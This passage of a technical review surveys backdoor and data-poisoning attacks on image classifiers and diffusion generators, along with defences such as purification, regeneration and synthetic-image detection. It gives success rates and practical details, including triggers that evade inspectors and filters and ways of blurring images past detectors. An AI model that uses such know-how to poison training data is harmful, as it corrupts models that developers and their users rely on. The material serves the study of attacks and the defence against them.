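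DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61.1%. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers stopped patches in its middle layers from exchanging information with distant patches, but hardly changed when they blocked only exchanges between neighbours. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides further evidence that recent transformers use shape. It tested whether these models separate objects from their backgrounds by shape, and randomising the textures made no difference to several of them. This doesn't rule out that they also use texture.

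### What this predicts for structurally wrong poison

A clean-label backdoor works best when the poisoned images are hard for the network to classify without the trigger. If a basic ResNet-50 can recognise most objects with their parts in the wrong places, it should classify a dog with five legs about as easily as one with four, so the extra leg should neither help nor hinder the attack.

A model that depends more on layout, such as SigLIP, might be less confident about the five-legged dog. Training would then put more weight on the trigger, so the structural fault could make the attack stronger. Structural faults might instead weaken an attack like Nightshade, where the model has to learn what the generated object looks like. If the generated cats are all malformed in different ways, the model has a less consistent pattern to learn.

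The effects may be small in both cases, because an extra leg changes an image much less than shuffling it does. These tests also used networks that were already trained, whereas a network trained from scratch on a poisoned dataset learns partly from that dataset which features are useful.

An experiment could test the predictions by building two sets of poisoned images from the same patches, one with the parts in the right places and one with them rearranged. If both sets had the same trigger and labels, any difference in attack success would come from structure. There may be no published poisoning experiment that varies structure while holding texture fixed in this way.

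### Blurring the base image

Xu and colleagues report a related test in an appendix on latent diffusion models. The attack they studied teaches a model the style of a copyrighted picture without putting that picture in the training set. The attacker alters a different base image until its features match those of the copyrighted picture. The victim then trains the model to associate a new word with the altered image.

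In this test, the picture to be copied showed the Tübingen riverfront in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the base image showed the same view in watercolour. As Xu and colleagues blurred the base image more, the van Gogh swirls in the model's output faded. With a blur filter more than 10 pixels wide, the model learned nothing useful. They conclude that the attack depends on preserving the structure of the base image.

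However, blur removes fine detail before it removes layout, so the loss of detail could explain the failure. The base image also had the same layout as the image whose style the attacker wanted. The attack may therefore need the two images to match, whether or not the scene they show is physically possible.

The attack also failed when Xu and colleagues chose a copyrighted picture with a simpler layout, a glowing moon in a blue sky. But this picture differed in subject as well as layout. The appendix illustrates both results with sample images but gives no success rates.

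### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker can't easily edit a live camera image before the classifier receives it, but can wear a physical trigger or place one in the scene. The classifier then has to recognise the trigger under different lighting and from different angles.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven such triggers on face recognition: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without the objects, and collected 3,205 images. They labelled the poisoned photographs with a false name and made them 25% of the training set. They then adapted three networks that already recognised faces.

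Five of the triggers succeeded at least 94% of the time on all three networks. White tape did so on two, but reached only 81% on the third. Earrings succeeded 58%, 69% and 85% of the time, and the network with the 85% rate was only 63% accurate on ordinary photographs. The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. Like other early physical backdoors, it also used false labels, which human inspectors can spot, as Dao, Doan and Wong point out in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*.

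The earrings failed because of where people wear them. When the researchers digitally moved them to the middle of the face and retrained the network, success rose from 69% to 99%, even though an earring there is obviously out of place. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered success from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered it from 98% to 72%. The networks based their decisions mainly on the centre of the face, so a trigger there had more influence.

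Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no photographs of people wearing the trigger. They digitally added sunglasses or a bandana to ordinary photographs and trained on those. Real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoor about as well as the digital ones. The attacker therefore does not need a real photograph of the trigger in place, though the researchers did not measure how natural the edited photographs looked. According to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), a later attack on lane detection for self-driving cars had the same result with traffic cones.

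### Triggers already in public datasets

The 2022 study looked for photographs that already contain an object that could serve as a trigger. Many photographs in ImageNet and Open Images, a public collection with several labels per photograph, show more than one object. If jeans appear in photographs of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas, an attacker could relabel those photographs as one chosen class and turn jeans into a trigger.

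To find such objects, Wenger and colleagues built a network linking objects that appear together, with each link weighted by the number of shared photographs. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. These should rarely appear with one another, because otherwise the classifier might learn the wrong connection. On Open Images, backdoors with this restriction averaged 68% success and 72% clean accuracy over three training runs, compared with 63% and 58% without it. A classifier with no backdoor had a clean accuracy of 79%.

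The poisoned images made up about 20% of each training set. They were real photographs, so their perspective, shadows and scale were correct. The attack was still less successful than those using most of the face-recognition triggers, which means a fully consistent scene doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the two studies used different tasks and networks, and jeans and chairs vary more from one picture to the next than a particular pair of sunglasses does.

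### Adding objects with a generator

Image generators make it much easier to create pictures with physical triggers. In *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, Yang, La and colleagues (2023) tried two methods on five classes: dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs. The first used an editing model to add a tennis ball or a book to existing photographs. The second used Stable Diffusion to create the whole training set from text. Both methods used an automatic score to discard images that looked unnatural or didn't match their descriptions.

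The researchers then photographed real objects with and without the triggers and tested the classifiers on those pictures. "Dog" was the attacker's target class. The table shows the results with 10% of the whole training set poisoned.

| Training images | Trigger | Success on synthetic test images | Success on real photographs | Clean accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs | Tennis ball | 80.2% | 81.7% | 78.6% |
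| Edited photographs | Book | 77.0% | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| Fully generated | Tennis ball | 88.0% | 91.5% | 58.4% |
| Fully generated | Book | 96.9% | 57.8% | 61.2% |

Backdoors from edited and generated pictures thus worked on real scenes. The tennis ball transferred to real photographs better than the book, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the ball's more consistent appearance. Books vary more, so a classifier trained on one kind may not respond to another. As the researchers changed the poison rate, the generated book's success rate on real photographs ranged from 58% to 84%. Its success rate on synthetic images stayed between 97% and 98%, so a test on those alone would have missed the variation.

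Yang and colleagues noticed faults in their synthetic images, including unnatural parts and missing triggers or subjects. The backdoors worked despite these faults, but the study did not compare faulty images with faultless ones. The fully generated images tended to have larger triggers in the foreground, which could explain the tennis ball's higher success rate.

Some of the apparent success may not be caused by the poisoning. Dogs often appear with tennis balls, so even an unpoisoned classifier might be more likely to label a photograph "dog" if it contains a ball. The classifiers trained on generated images also mislabelled about four in ten clean photographs, and some of those mistakes could count as successful attacks. The main results don't include a test of an unpoisoned classifier on the same triggered photographs, which would show how large these effects are.

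### Logos that blend into the scene

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied how well people can spot poisoned images. Their attack makes a text-to-image model add a company's logo to its pictures even when the prompt doesn't mention one. The attacker puts the logo in many training images and leaves the captions unchanged.

The attack relies on repetition. In a first experiment, the researchers trained SDXL on pictures of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated from ordinary prompts, such as one for a campfire scene.

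For the logos, the researchers used a generator to find a place in each image where the logo would look natural, such as a backpack or a chair. The generator then redrew that area in the style of the original picture. They tested the attack on 3,000 Midjourney images and on a set of 78 tarot cards. The table shows how often the logo appeared in pictures generated from new prompts, averaged over eight invented logos.

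| Share of training set with logo | Trained on Midjourney images | Trained on tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

An automatic detector counted the logos, and human judges confirmed about 85% of the cases they checked. The models followed prompts almost as well as models trained on the original Midjourney images. The attack needed much less poison when the researchers tied the logo to a word. When 5% of the training images were backpack pictures containing the logo, it appeared in 48.5% of the pictures generated from backpack prompts.

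The model also learned logos that the researchers had pasted at random positions. It reproduced them prominently, like watermarks, whereas the blended logos appeared on objects in the scene. A model can thus learn a logo that doesn't fit the picture, but its own images may show the same poor fit. This matters more for a generator than for a classifier, which outputs only a label.

### What inspectors notice

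Jang and colleagues asked people to accept or reject 50 images, one at a time, as if preparing a training set. Half the images contained a logo, and the instructions warned that some had been edited. People rejected few of the images with blended logos but easily spotted those with pasted logos. GPT-4o rejected slightly more of the blended images than people did, but its rejection rate for them was only a little higher than its rate for clean images.

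The test somewhat favoured the attacker, because the researchers chose detailed pictures and left out images, such as snowfields, where the logo repeatedly looked unrealistic. The blended logos also differed from the pasted ones in position, style and sharpness, so the result doesn't show which of these differences people noticed. Inspectors might miss other structural errors, such as a shadow in the wrong place, more easily than they would miss a logo.

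Automatic checks can have trouble detecting objects that belong in the scene. In the face-recognition study, Wenger and colleagues used a defence called Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual patterns in a network's features. It found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, but removing these and retraining the network reduced the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. They suggest that everyday objects, unlike artificial patterns, produce features much like those of ordinary images.

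Looking at several images together can expose a pattern that seems harmless in each one. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o a series of poisoned images, it consistently found the logo in later images after noticing it in one. Combining four images into one picture also often revealed the logo, but GPT-4o still missed some. The researchers give examples but no detection rate, and they note that checking a large dataset this way would take a lot of computing power.

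The method works because the attacker has to repeat the logo for the model to learn it, even if better blending hides the logo in each picture. The method would probably be less useful against objects that naturally recur, such as tennis balls in pictures of dogs. It would also miss attacks like the one by Souri and colleagues, in which the poisoned images never show the trigger.

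## Does poison survive when a generator reproduces the images?

Poison can survive generation, but how much survives depends mainly on the trigger. A generator trained on poisoned images can pass on a coarse trigger, such as stripes, with almost no loss of effect, while faint and detailed triggers become less effective. Defenders can use this loss by passing suspect training images through a clean generator, which removes many simple triggers. However, the regenerated images are worse training data than the originals, and in the one published test against a trigger added during generation, this defense reduced the trigger's success only modestly.

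### Why generators lose fine patterns

Lu and colleagues identify three causes for the loss of poison in reproduced images. The first is the compression stage of latent diffusion models, which also removed fine detail from clean photographs in tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues. The second is denoising, which smooths the images. The third affects generators already trained on a vast image collection, such as Stable Diffusion. Brief extra training on poisoned images does little to change what these generators have learned about fine detail.

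A simplified calculation shows why the size of a trigger matters during denoising. Suppose the trigger brightens part of an image by $\delta$. Adding noise shrinks this difference to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$ and adds random variation of typical size $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ again runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. A denoiser that averages over $n$ neighbouring pixels reduces the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The strength of the trigger relative to the remaining noise is then

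$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,\bar\alpha_t}\;\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.05$ and pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the ratio is 0.1 for a single pixel but 2 for a patch 20 pixels square. The noisy image therefore contains good evidence of the patch but almost none of a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next. A network that has trained on the same fine pattern many times can do better than plain averaging, which gives attackers who supply the generator an advantage over those whose images only pass through one.

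### Training on images from a poisoned generator

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch on photographs with a trigger on every airplane. They generated the same number of images for each class, mixed these with an equal number of clean photographs, and trained a classifier on the mixture. Half of the airplane images, or 5% of the training set, therefore came from the poisoned generator. For comparison, they put the same triggers directly on photographs at the same 5% rate. They repeated the experiment with the trigger on only half of the generator's airplanes, a poison rate of 2.5%.

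| Trigger | On photographs, 5% | Through the generator, all airplanes poisoned | On photographs, 2.5% | Through the generator, half poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (stripes across the image) | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| Label-Consistent | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| COMBAT | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |
| Narcissus | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |

With every airplane poisoned, the two simple triggers lost nothing and the two detailed ones lost 23 and 36 points. The stripes were also stronger, changing pixel values by up to 40 levels out of 255, compared with about 10 for COMBAT. Strength cannot fully explain the difference in losses, because Narcissus changed pixels by up to 16 levels and still lost more than COMBAT. The paper reports one figure per setting, so the small gains for the simple triggers may be due to chance.

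Losses grew when the generator trained on a mixture of clean and triggered airplanes, because it reproduced the trigger less consistently. The stripes now lost 15 points instead of gaining three.

This generator worked directly on pixels and had no earlier training, so denoising is the only one of the three causes that can apply to it. A larger experiment added compression. Lu and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes and tested the attack on ten of them. The stripes fell from 75.6% to 66.8%. A smoother version of COMBAT, designed to withstand blurring, fell from 74.5% to 51.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same version fell from 97.72% to 79.80%, a smaller proportional loss. Compression may account for the difference, but the image size and the classifier changed too.

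Training a generator from scratch takes hundreds of hours of processor time, so most attackers would instead fine-tune an existing one, which took about an hour. However, what the pretrained model had already learned interfered with the attack. Plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion on images with the COMBAT trigger gave a success rate of only 2.5%. A modified method, which changed both the trigger and the fine-tuning to help the pattern survive, reached 46.5%, or 26.4% without the change to the trigger. The 46.5% figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the tests used a stronger trigger than the training images did.

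A developer who relies on FID could easily miss the poison, because a poisoned generator can score about as well as a clean one. On CIFAR-10, the clean generator scored 9.03 and the fully poisoned ones scored between 8.99 and 9.47. For Stable Diffusion, the modified method raised FID only from 23.07 to 24.84. Plain fine-tuning was much easier to notice, with an FID of 79.21, because the trigger leaked into other classes and spoiled their images.

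The poisoning did not show up in clean accuracy either. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs reached 93.8%, and adding images from any of the poisoned generators raised this to at least 94.1%, an improvement the developer would expect from synthetic data.

The attack also worked when developers had few or no photographs. In one test, Lu and colleagues used CLIP's existing image features and trained only a final classification layer on generated images. The attack succeeded up to 64.5% of the time. In another test, the training set had five photographs and 800 generated images per class. The generated images raised clean accuracy by more than ten points, and the backdoor still worked.

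### A generator that produces mislabelled traffic signs

A poisoned generator can also cause wrong labels. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a developer asks for one traffic sign and sometimes gets a different one with a small magenta square on it. If the developer labels images by their prompts, the result is a dirty-label attack, even though nobody has tampered with the labels. In a clean-label version, the generator produces the requested sign and adds the square.

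The researchers tested the attack on German signs and a new collection of Canadian and US signs. They generated the training images with two common sampling methods, a slow one and a faster one that developers are more likely to use. The table shows how often the square then fooled the classifiers.

| What the generator sometimes produces | German signs, slow | German signs, fast | North American signs, slow | North American signs, fast |
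|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular wrong sign, with the square | 80.3% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| Any wrong sign, with the square | 98.5% | 79.0% | 86.9% | 96.5% |
| The right sign, with the square | 28.4% | 17.6% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| No backdoor | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

The clean-label version was the weakest of the three attacks in every column. FID again gave little sign of the poisoning, differing from that of clean generators by between −1.03 and +0.90. Success sometimes depended heavily on the sampling method, which the attacker doesn't control. With the same generator of North American signs, the backdoor worked every time under one method and about half the time under the other.

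### Triggers that become more common

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that a trigger can appear more often in generated images than in the images the generator trained on. They used ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They added a black-and-white square to 10% of the images outside the "garbage truck" class and captioned the altered images as garbage trucks. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on this data, 73.4% of the images it generated when prompted for a garbage truck contained the square.

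The rise is smaller than a comparison between 10% and 73.4% suggests, because all the poisoned images had the same caption. If $p$ is the share of other images that the attacker poisons, $N_o$ the number of other images and $N_t$ the number of real target images, the share of triggered images among those captioned as the target is

$$p_t = \frac{pN_o}{pN_o + N_t}$$

With ten classes of equal size and $p = 10\%$, this share is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, and the generator raised it to 73%. On Caltech15, a set of 15 classes with 200 photographs each, the share rose from 58% to 94%. Pan and colleagues found a larger increase when they made the generator follow its prompts more strictly.

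Of the generated images, 54% showed the square but no garbage truck, much like the mislabelled training images. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square on it, a combination that appeared nowhere in the training set. The generator had learned to associate the square with the words "garbage truck" separately from the rest of the picture.

At a poison rate of 1%, most of the triggered images matched the prompt, but from about 5%, most were mismatched. Pan and colleagues call this change a phase transition. With clean-label poison, the trigger also became more common, but every generated image matched its prompt.

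This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that a half-poisoned class weakens the attack. The difference may be because Pan and colleagues checked whether a trigger was present, while Lu and colleagues measured whether the trigger fooled a classifier. A detailed pattern could appear in many images and still be too blurred to work. Pan and colleagues also used more conspicuous triggers and had the generator follow its prompts more strictly.

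### When the output is safer than the original data

The phase transition suggests a defence. At a low poison rate, the generator turns mislabelled pictures into correctly labelled ones, so a developer might do better to train on its output than on the poisoned photographs. Pan and colleagues tested this with the square, a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image, and WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. The table shows the attack success rates.

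| Dataset and trigger | 1% poison, original images | 1% poison, generated images | 5% poison, original images | 5% poison, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.1% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 64.6% | 1.4% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette, warping | 95.7% | 1.7% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 95.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 83.0% | 47.7% | 95.9% | 64.8% |
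| Caltech15, warping | 90.0% | 29.6% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

Attacks succeeded less often with generated images in every case, but some still worked. At the lower poison rate, success fell below 2% for all three triggers on ImageNette, but for only one on Caltech15. A correctly labelled image of a truck with a square on it is still a clean-label backdoor, and Lu and colleagues showed that a well-designed clean-label trigger can remain effective after generation.

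Clean accuracy fell from about 99% to between 91% and 97% on ImageNette, and from almost 100% to between 87% and 91% on Caltech15. The true loss is probably larger, because the classifiers apparently started from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. Those photographs include all ten ImageNette classes, so the classifiers had less to learn from the generated images.

Pan and colleagues also used a poisoned diffusion model as a classifier, by checking which class name let it remove noise from an image most accurately. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, the square fooled this classifier 62.4% of the time, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. Ignoring the parts of the image with the largest errors, which tended to be where the square was, reduced the rate to 13.6% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. With 5% poison, the rate was 39.0% even after this adjustment.

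### Cleaning images with noise

In those experiments, the generator was trained on poisoned images. A defender can instead use a clean generator to regenerate each suspect image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) applied this idea to images that attackers had altered to fool an already trained classifier. The defender adds noise to obscure the alteration, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

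*The Devil's Advocate* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) applied the method to "unexploitable" training data, meaning photographs faintly altered so that models trained on them perform badly. People can use such alterations to protect personal photographs, so the defender here is the party who wants to train on them without permission. Technically, the protection is an availability attack on every image in the training set.

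Seven kinds of protection reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to between 8% and 25%. Regenerating the protected images raised accuracy to between 86% and 92%. Regenerating unprotected photographs lowered it to 90.2%, so most of the remaining gap comes from training on copies rather than from surviving poison.

These alterations were fragile. Ordinary JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, restored accuracy to at least 79% for six of the seven kinds and to 69% for the other. Regeneration did better mainly because it damaged the images less. JPEG compression lowered accuracy to 85.0% even on unprotected photographs.

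Results varied more on 100 ImageNet classes, where a classifier trained on clean photographs reached 80.1% accuracy. Regeneration raised accuracy from 1.8% to 72.8% against one kind of protection, but only from 13.3% to 39.8% against another. A third kind had reduced accuracy only slightly, to 74.7%, and regeneration lowered it further, to 71.1%.

The amount of noise is the main choice the defender has to make. When Dolatabadi and colleagues added too little, the alteration survived. When they added too much, it disappeared along with the content that the classifier needed. They also proved a theorem about this trade-off. Let $\delta$ be the alteration, $d$ the number of pixel values, $\Delta$ the average squared distance between the clean image and images from the generator's distribution, and $\mu$ a positive constant. If the noise level $t^*\beta_{t^*}$ satisfies

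$$2\log\frac{2\|\delta\|^2 + 4d}{\mu\Delta} \;\le\; t^*\beta_{t^*} \;\le\; \frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

then the average squared error of the regenerated image is at most $2(\mu+1)\Delta$. The lower limit rises with the size of the alteration, so a larger one needs more noise. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee about quality. The two limits leave room for a noise level only if $\mu\Delta$ is at least about $2.8d$, which allows an error of more than $5.6d$. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, no two images can differ by more than $4d$.

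*ODPure* (2026) describes the same dilemma for object detectors, where purification can be too weak to disable the trigger or strong enough to destroy the fine detail needed for detection. The kind of disturbance also matters, since blurring images greatly reduced the success of a chessboard trigger, while changing their contrast hardly affected it. *ECLIPSE* (2024) reports that noise weakens some poisons more than others, and adds a second, light form of corruption to deal with what remains. It also needs less clean data because it trains its diffusion model on an enlarged version of a very small clean set.

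The generator should ideally be trained on clean images. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried a diffusion model trained on protected CIFAR-10 images. Against one kind of protection, it raised accuracy from 15.8% to 61.7%, compared with 89.4% for a clean generator. A generator that has learned a pattern from its training data is less likely to remove it.

### Variations that remove the trigger but keep the wrong label

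A more drastic approach replaces each image with a new picture of similar content. *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues, 2023) did this with Versatile Diffusion, a general-purpose generator that can extract an image's main features and generate a new picture from them. A small patch in the corner contributes little to those features, so the new picture usually leaves it out.

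Removing the trigger doesn't correct a false label. If the attacker has labelled a dog as a cat, the variation is a clean picture of a dog still labelled "cat". Struppek and colleagues therefore used knowledge distillation, in which one network's predictions help to train another. They trained a "teacher" on the original, possibly poisoned photographs, then trained a "student" on the variations, using both the variations' labels and the teacher's predictions. When the trigger is gone, the teacher should classify the dog correctly and so counteract the false label.

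The table shows attack success rates on 100 ImageNet classes with 1% of the training images poisoned. The first three triggers are small squares in a corner, and the last two are faint patterns over the whole image.

| Trigger | Original photographs | Variations alone | Variations with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard square | 99.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| White square | 95.9% | 62.9% | 0.4% |
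| Black square | 94.4% | 67.8% | 0.7% |
| Random noise | 91.1% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Hello Kitty | 80.0% | 1.9% | 84.3% |

Even without poison, training on variations alone lowered clean accuracy from 74.7% to 54.0%, and adding the teacher brought it back to 72.6%. On ImageNette, which has ten classes, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.6% and recovered to 81.1%. These networks were trained from scratch, so the results show better than Pan's how much accuracy a classifier loses when it learns mainly from variations. The loss may be larger with 100 classes because the differences between them are finer, and a variation can easily blur them.

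The Hello Kitty result shows the risk of using a teacher. Struppek and colleagues noticed that the variations often contained pink areas or flowers, which may have acted as new triggers. But the student trained on variations alone almost completely ignored the original trigger, so the backdoor probably came back through the teacher. The teacher had learned it from the poisoned photographs and could pass it on whenever a variation contained enough of the pattern. The effect was much smaller on ImageNette, where the teacher raised the same attack's success from 4.1% to 18.8%.

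Brightly coloured triggers could also survive. A blue square on ImageNette images succeeded 98.6% of the time with variations alone and 97.5% with a teacher, because the generator tended to put similar patches in its own images. The teacher reduced a red square's success from 98.9% to 24.1% and a yellow one's from 96.8% to 1.4%. Size alone doesn't determine whether a trigger survives, since these squares were all the same size and a checkerboard nearly three times as wide as the original succeeded less than 1% of the time with a teacher.

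To check whether generation was necessary, the researchers trained the student on the original ImageNette photographs, altered strongly by ordinary methods such as rotation and colour shifts. The noise trigger still succeeded 94.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% when they used generated variations and a teacher, so generation did make a difference against this trigger. The comparison is less informative for the corner squares, because rotating and shifting an image can move or cut off the square.

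Each variation took slightly less than a second to generate. At that speed, regenerating all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs would take about two weeks on one processor.

### Regenerating only the suspicious images

If copies make worse training data, a defender can limit the damage by replacing as few images as possible. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) does this. It trains a classifier on the poisoned data so that the classifier learns the backdoor. The method then adds noise to every image and removes it over several rounds, and records how the classifier labels the intermediate versions.

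If a bird image with a trigger is labeled "airplane", the classifier's prediction changes from "airplane" to "bird" once regeneration removes the trigger. The prediction for a clean airplane image should stay the same throughout. DataElixir uses these changes in prediction to find suspicious images and the attacker's target class. It replaces suspicious images in that class with regenerated versions, corrects their labels, and keeps the other originals.

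Zhou and colleagues tested the method against nine attacks and compared it with four other ways of cleaning a dataset. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was 3 to 17 points higher than with the other methods, and attack success was 11 to 85 points lower. These comparisons don't measure how much the cleaning reduced accuracy relative to untouched data.

PureGen, another defence, removes poison by moving the image in small steps towards the kind of image its generator has learned. According to *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), this purifies images well but takes too much computing for large training sets, since a diffusion model may need hundreds of steps per image. *PUREVQ-GAN* proposes a faster method that rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned codes. A faint alteration that matches none of the codes should disappear. Limiting the codes would normally blur the images, so the method also trains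 its decoder as a GAN to keep them sharp.

*SemPurify* (2026) notes that an earlier defence that used a diffusion model to restore purified images could still change small details. It tries to reduce these changes by extracting information about the image's content and using it to guide the restoration.

### Triggers that regeneration does not remove

Struppek and colleagues expected regeneration to work even better against less visible triggers, since nothing would lead a generator to include them in a new picture. The later attack by Xiang and colleagues appears to be a counterexample. Its trigger was invisible to the people who inspected it, yet DataElixir lowered the attack's success rate only from 98.27% to 78.28% on the small CIFAR-10 set, from 72.44% to 51.20% on ImageNet-10 and from 97.56% to 81.50% on CelebA.

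One explanation is the way the trigger enters the image. Xiang and colleagues change the compressed version of the image partway through generation, and the remaining denoising steps make the change part of a plausible image. A trigger that has already survived those steps may be more likely to survive another round than a pattern added to finished pixels, which has never gone through them.

The result may also reflect a weakness in how DataElixir finds poison. The method looks for images whose predicted label changes when the trigger is removed. In a clean-label attack, an airplane with a trigger is correctly labeled "airplane", so its predicted label may stay the same without the trigger. DataElixir could classify many of these poisoned images as clean and leave them unchanged. Xiang and colleagues do not report how many it replaced. They also give no attack success rate for an unpoisoned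 classifier, so some of the remaining success may not come from the poisoning.

Regenerating every image in the target class would show whether the trigger itself survives. If the attack's success rate stayed high and an unpoisoned classifier resisted the trigger, the first explanation would be right. Lu and colleagues' results support this explanation indirectly, because adapting a trigger to withstand blurring raised its success rate after fine-tuning from 26.4% to 46.5%. But their generator had been trained on the trigger, which a defender's generator would not have seen.

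An attacker can also use a pattern that ordinary photographs already contain. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for common natural patterns and changed only the labels of images that contained them. Distillation on clean data normally removes a backdoor because artificial triggers never appear in that data, but this backdoor still succeeded more than 96% of the time afterwards. They tested distillation, not regeneration, but a generator that reproduces photographs faithfully would probably reproduce their natural patterns too. Everyday objects used as triggers should also survive. For example, a regenerated picture of a dog with a tennis ball will usually still contain the ball if the generator preserves the scene's content.

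## Can poisoned images be caught by detecting that they are synthetic?

Detectors of synthetic images can catch only some poisoned images. These detectors look for traces of a generator, so they flag harmless synthetic images and miss poisoned photographs. They also miss many images from generators they were not trained on. Screening works best for datasets that should contain only photographs.

### How the detectors work

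A detector of generated images is usually another neural network that classifies each image as real or generated. It can use faint traces in the pixels, errors in what the picture shows, or both.

Pixel traces come from the way generators build images. Most of them enlarge a small grid of numbers in stages, and each enlargement calculates neighbouring pixels from the same few values. This leaves regularities that photographs lack. To make them easier to find, a detector can subtract from each pixel the average of the 3 by 3 block around it:

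$$r = x - \mathrm{Avg}_{3\times 3}(x)$$

Some detectors filter out most of an image's gradual colour changes, such as those in a sky or a wall, and examine the fine texture that remains. Others measure the image's frequencies, meaning how much of it consists of gradual changes and how much of rapid ones, because enlargement during generation can leave an unusual amount of rapid change. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built a small detector that uses both methods. It was 88.5% accurate on recent images, compared with 80.9% without the frequency measurements and 70.6% with only those measurements.

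Errors of content include impossible hands and the inconsistent perspective and shadows that Sarkar and colleagues studied. Most content-based detectors take features from a large pretrained network such as CLIP and learn from examples which features go with generated images, rather than checking for particular errors. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) points out that CLIP's features mainly reflect the subject of a picture. If the generated images in the training set show more castles than the photographs do, the detector may wrongly treat castles as a sign of generation.

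*CO-SPY* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared pixel-based and content-based detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two pixel-based detectors averaged about 85% accuracy across old and new generators, but light JPEG compression reduced their accuracy by about 17 points. Two content-based detectors lost only about two points under compression, but their accuracy on the newest generators was around 50%, no better than guessing.

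The team's own detector, CO-SPY, combines both kinds of evidence. For the content, it uses CLIP features. For the pixels, it passes the image $x$ through the encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ of a latent diffusion model and records the change:

$$\Delta = |D(E(x)) - x|$$

Most generated images already came from a similar decoder, so they change in a different pattern than photographs do. This pattern is coarser than the traces of enlargement and survives compression better. Two small networks then set the weights of the content and the pixels for each image. In a test with 22 generators and some compressed images, CO-SPY was 87.1% accurate, against 76.5% for the next-best detector. It was 77.4% accurate on images from five websites.

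### Results on recent images

Detecting synthetic images is fairly easy when the test images are of good quality and come from the same generators as the images the detector was trained on, according to *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening* (2026). A developer who collects images from the web can't count on either condition.

Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors, without retraining, on about 240,000 images. Half were photographs, and the rest came from 2025 or 2026 versions of 26 generators. Most detectors were right about half the time, and the best reached 55.4%. Three of them caught at most 0.2% of the generated images. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) describes the same tendency to label generated images as real when they differ from the detector's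 training images. Its title suggests adjusting the detector's decisions to fix this, but that would not have helped much in Ding and colleagues' tests, because the detectors' scores barely separated generated images from photographs.

Retraining on 12,660 images, half of them photographs and half from the same 26 generators, raised the accuracy of a detector called AIDE from 49.7% to 87.1%. The team's own detector reached 88.5%, but it was only 69.8% and 68.3% accurate on two other recent collections, even though some of their generators also appeared in its training data. It mislabelled 26% of the photographs in one collection and 47% in the other as synthetic, so a developer who used it as a filter could lose a large share of good images.

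An attacker could also get generated images past this detector by blurring them. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel lowered its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and doubling the blur made it nearly useless. Blurring would weaken poison made of faint pixel changes, but would barely affect a trigger such as a tennis ball.

Tests of how compression affects detection can be misleading if the photographs and the generated images come in different file formats. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports one set of experiments in which stronger compression seemed to improve one detection method slightly. Half of the gain disappeared when the researchers first saved every image in the same format and quality, and images from one older generator accounted for nearly all the rest.

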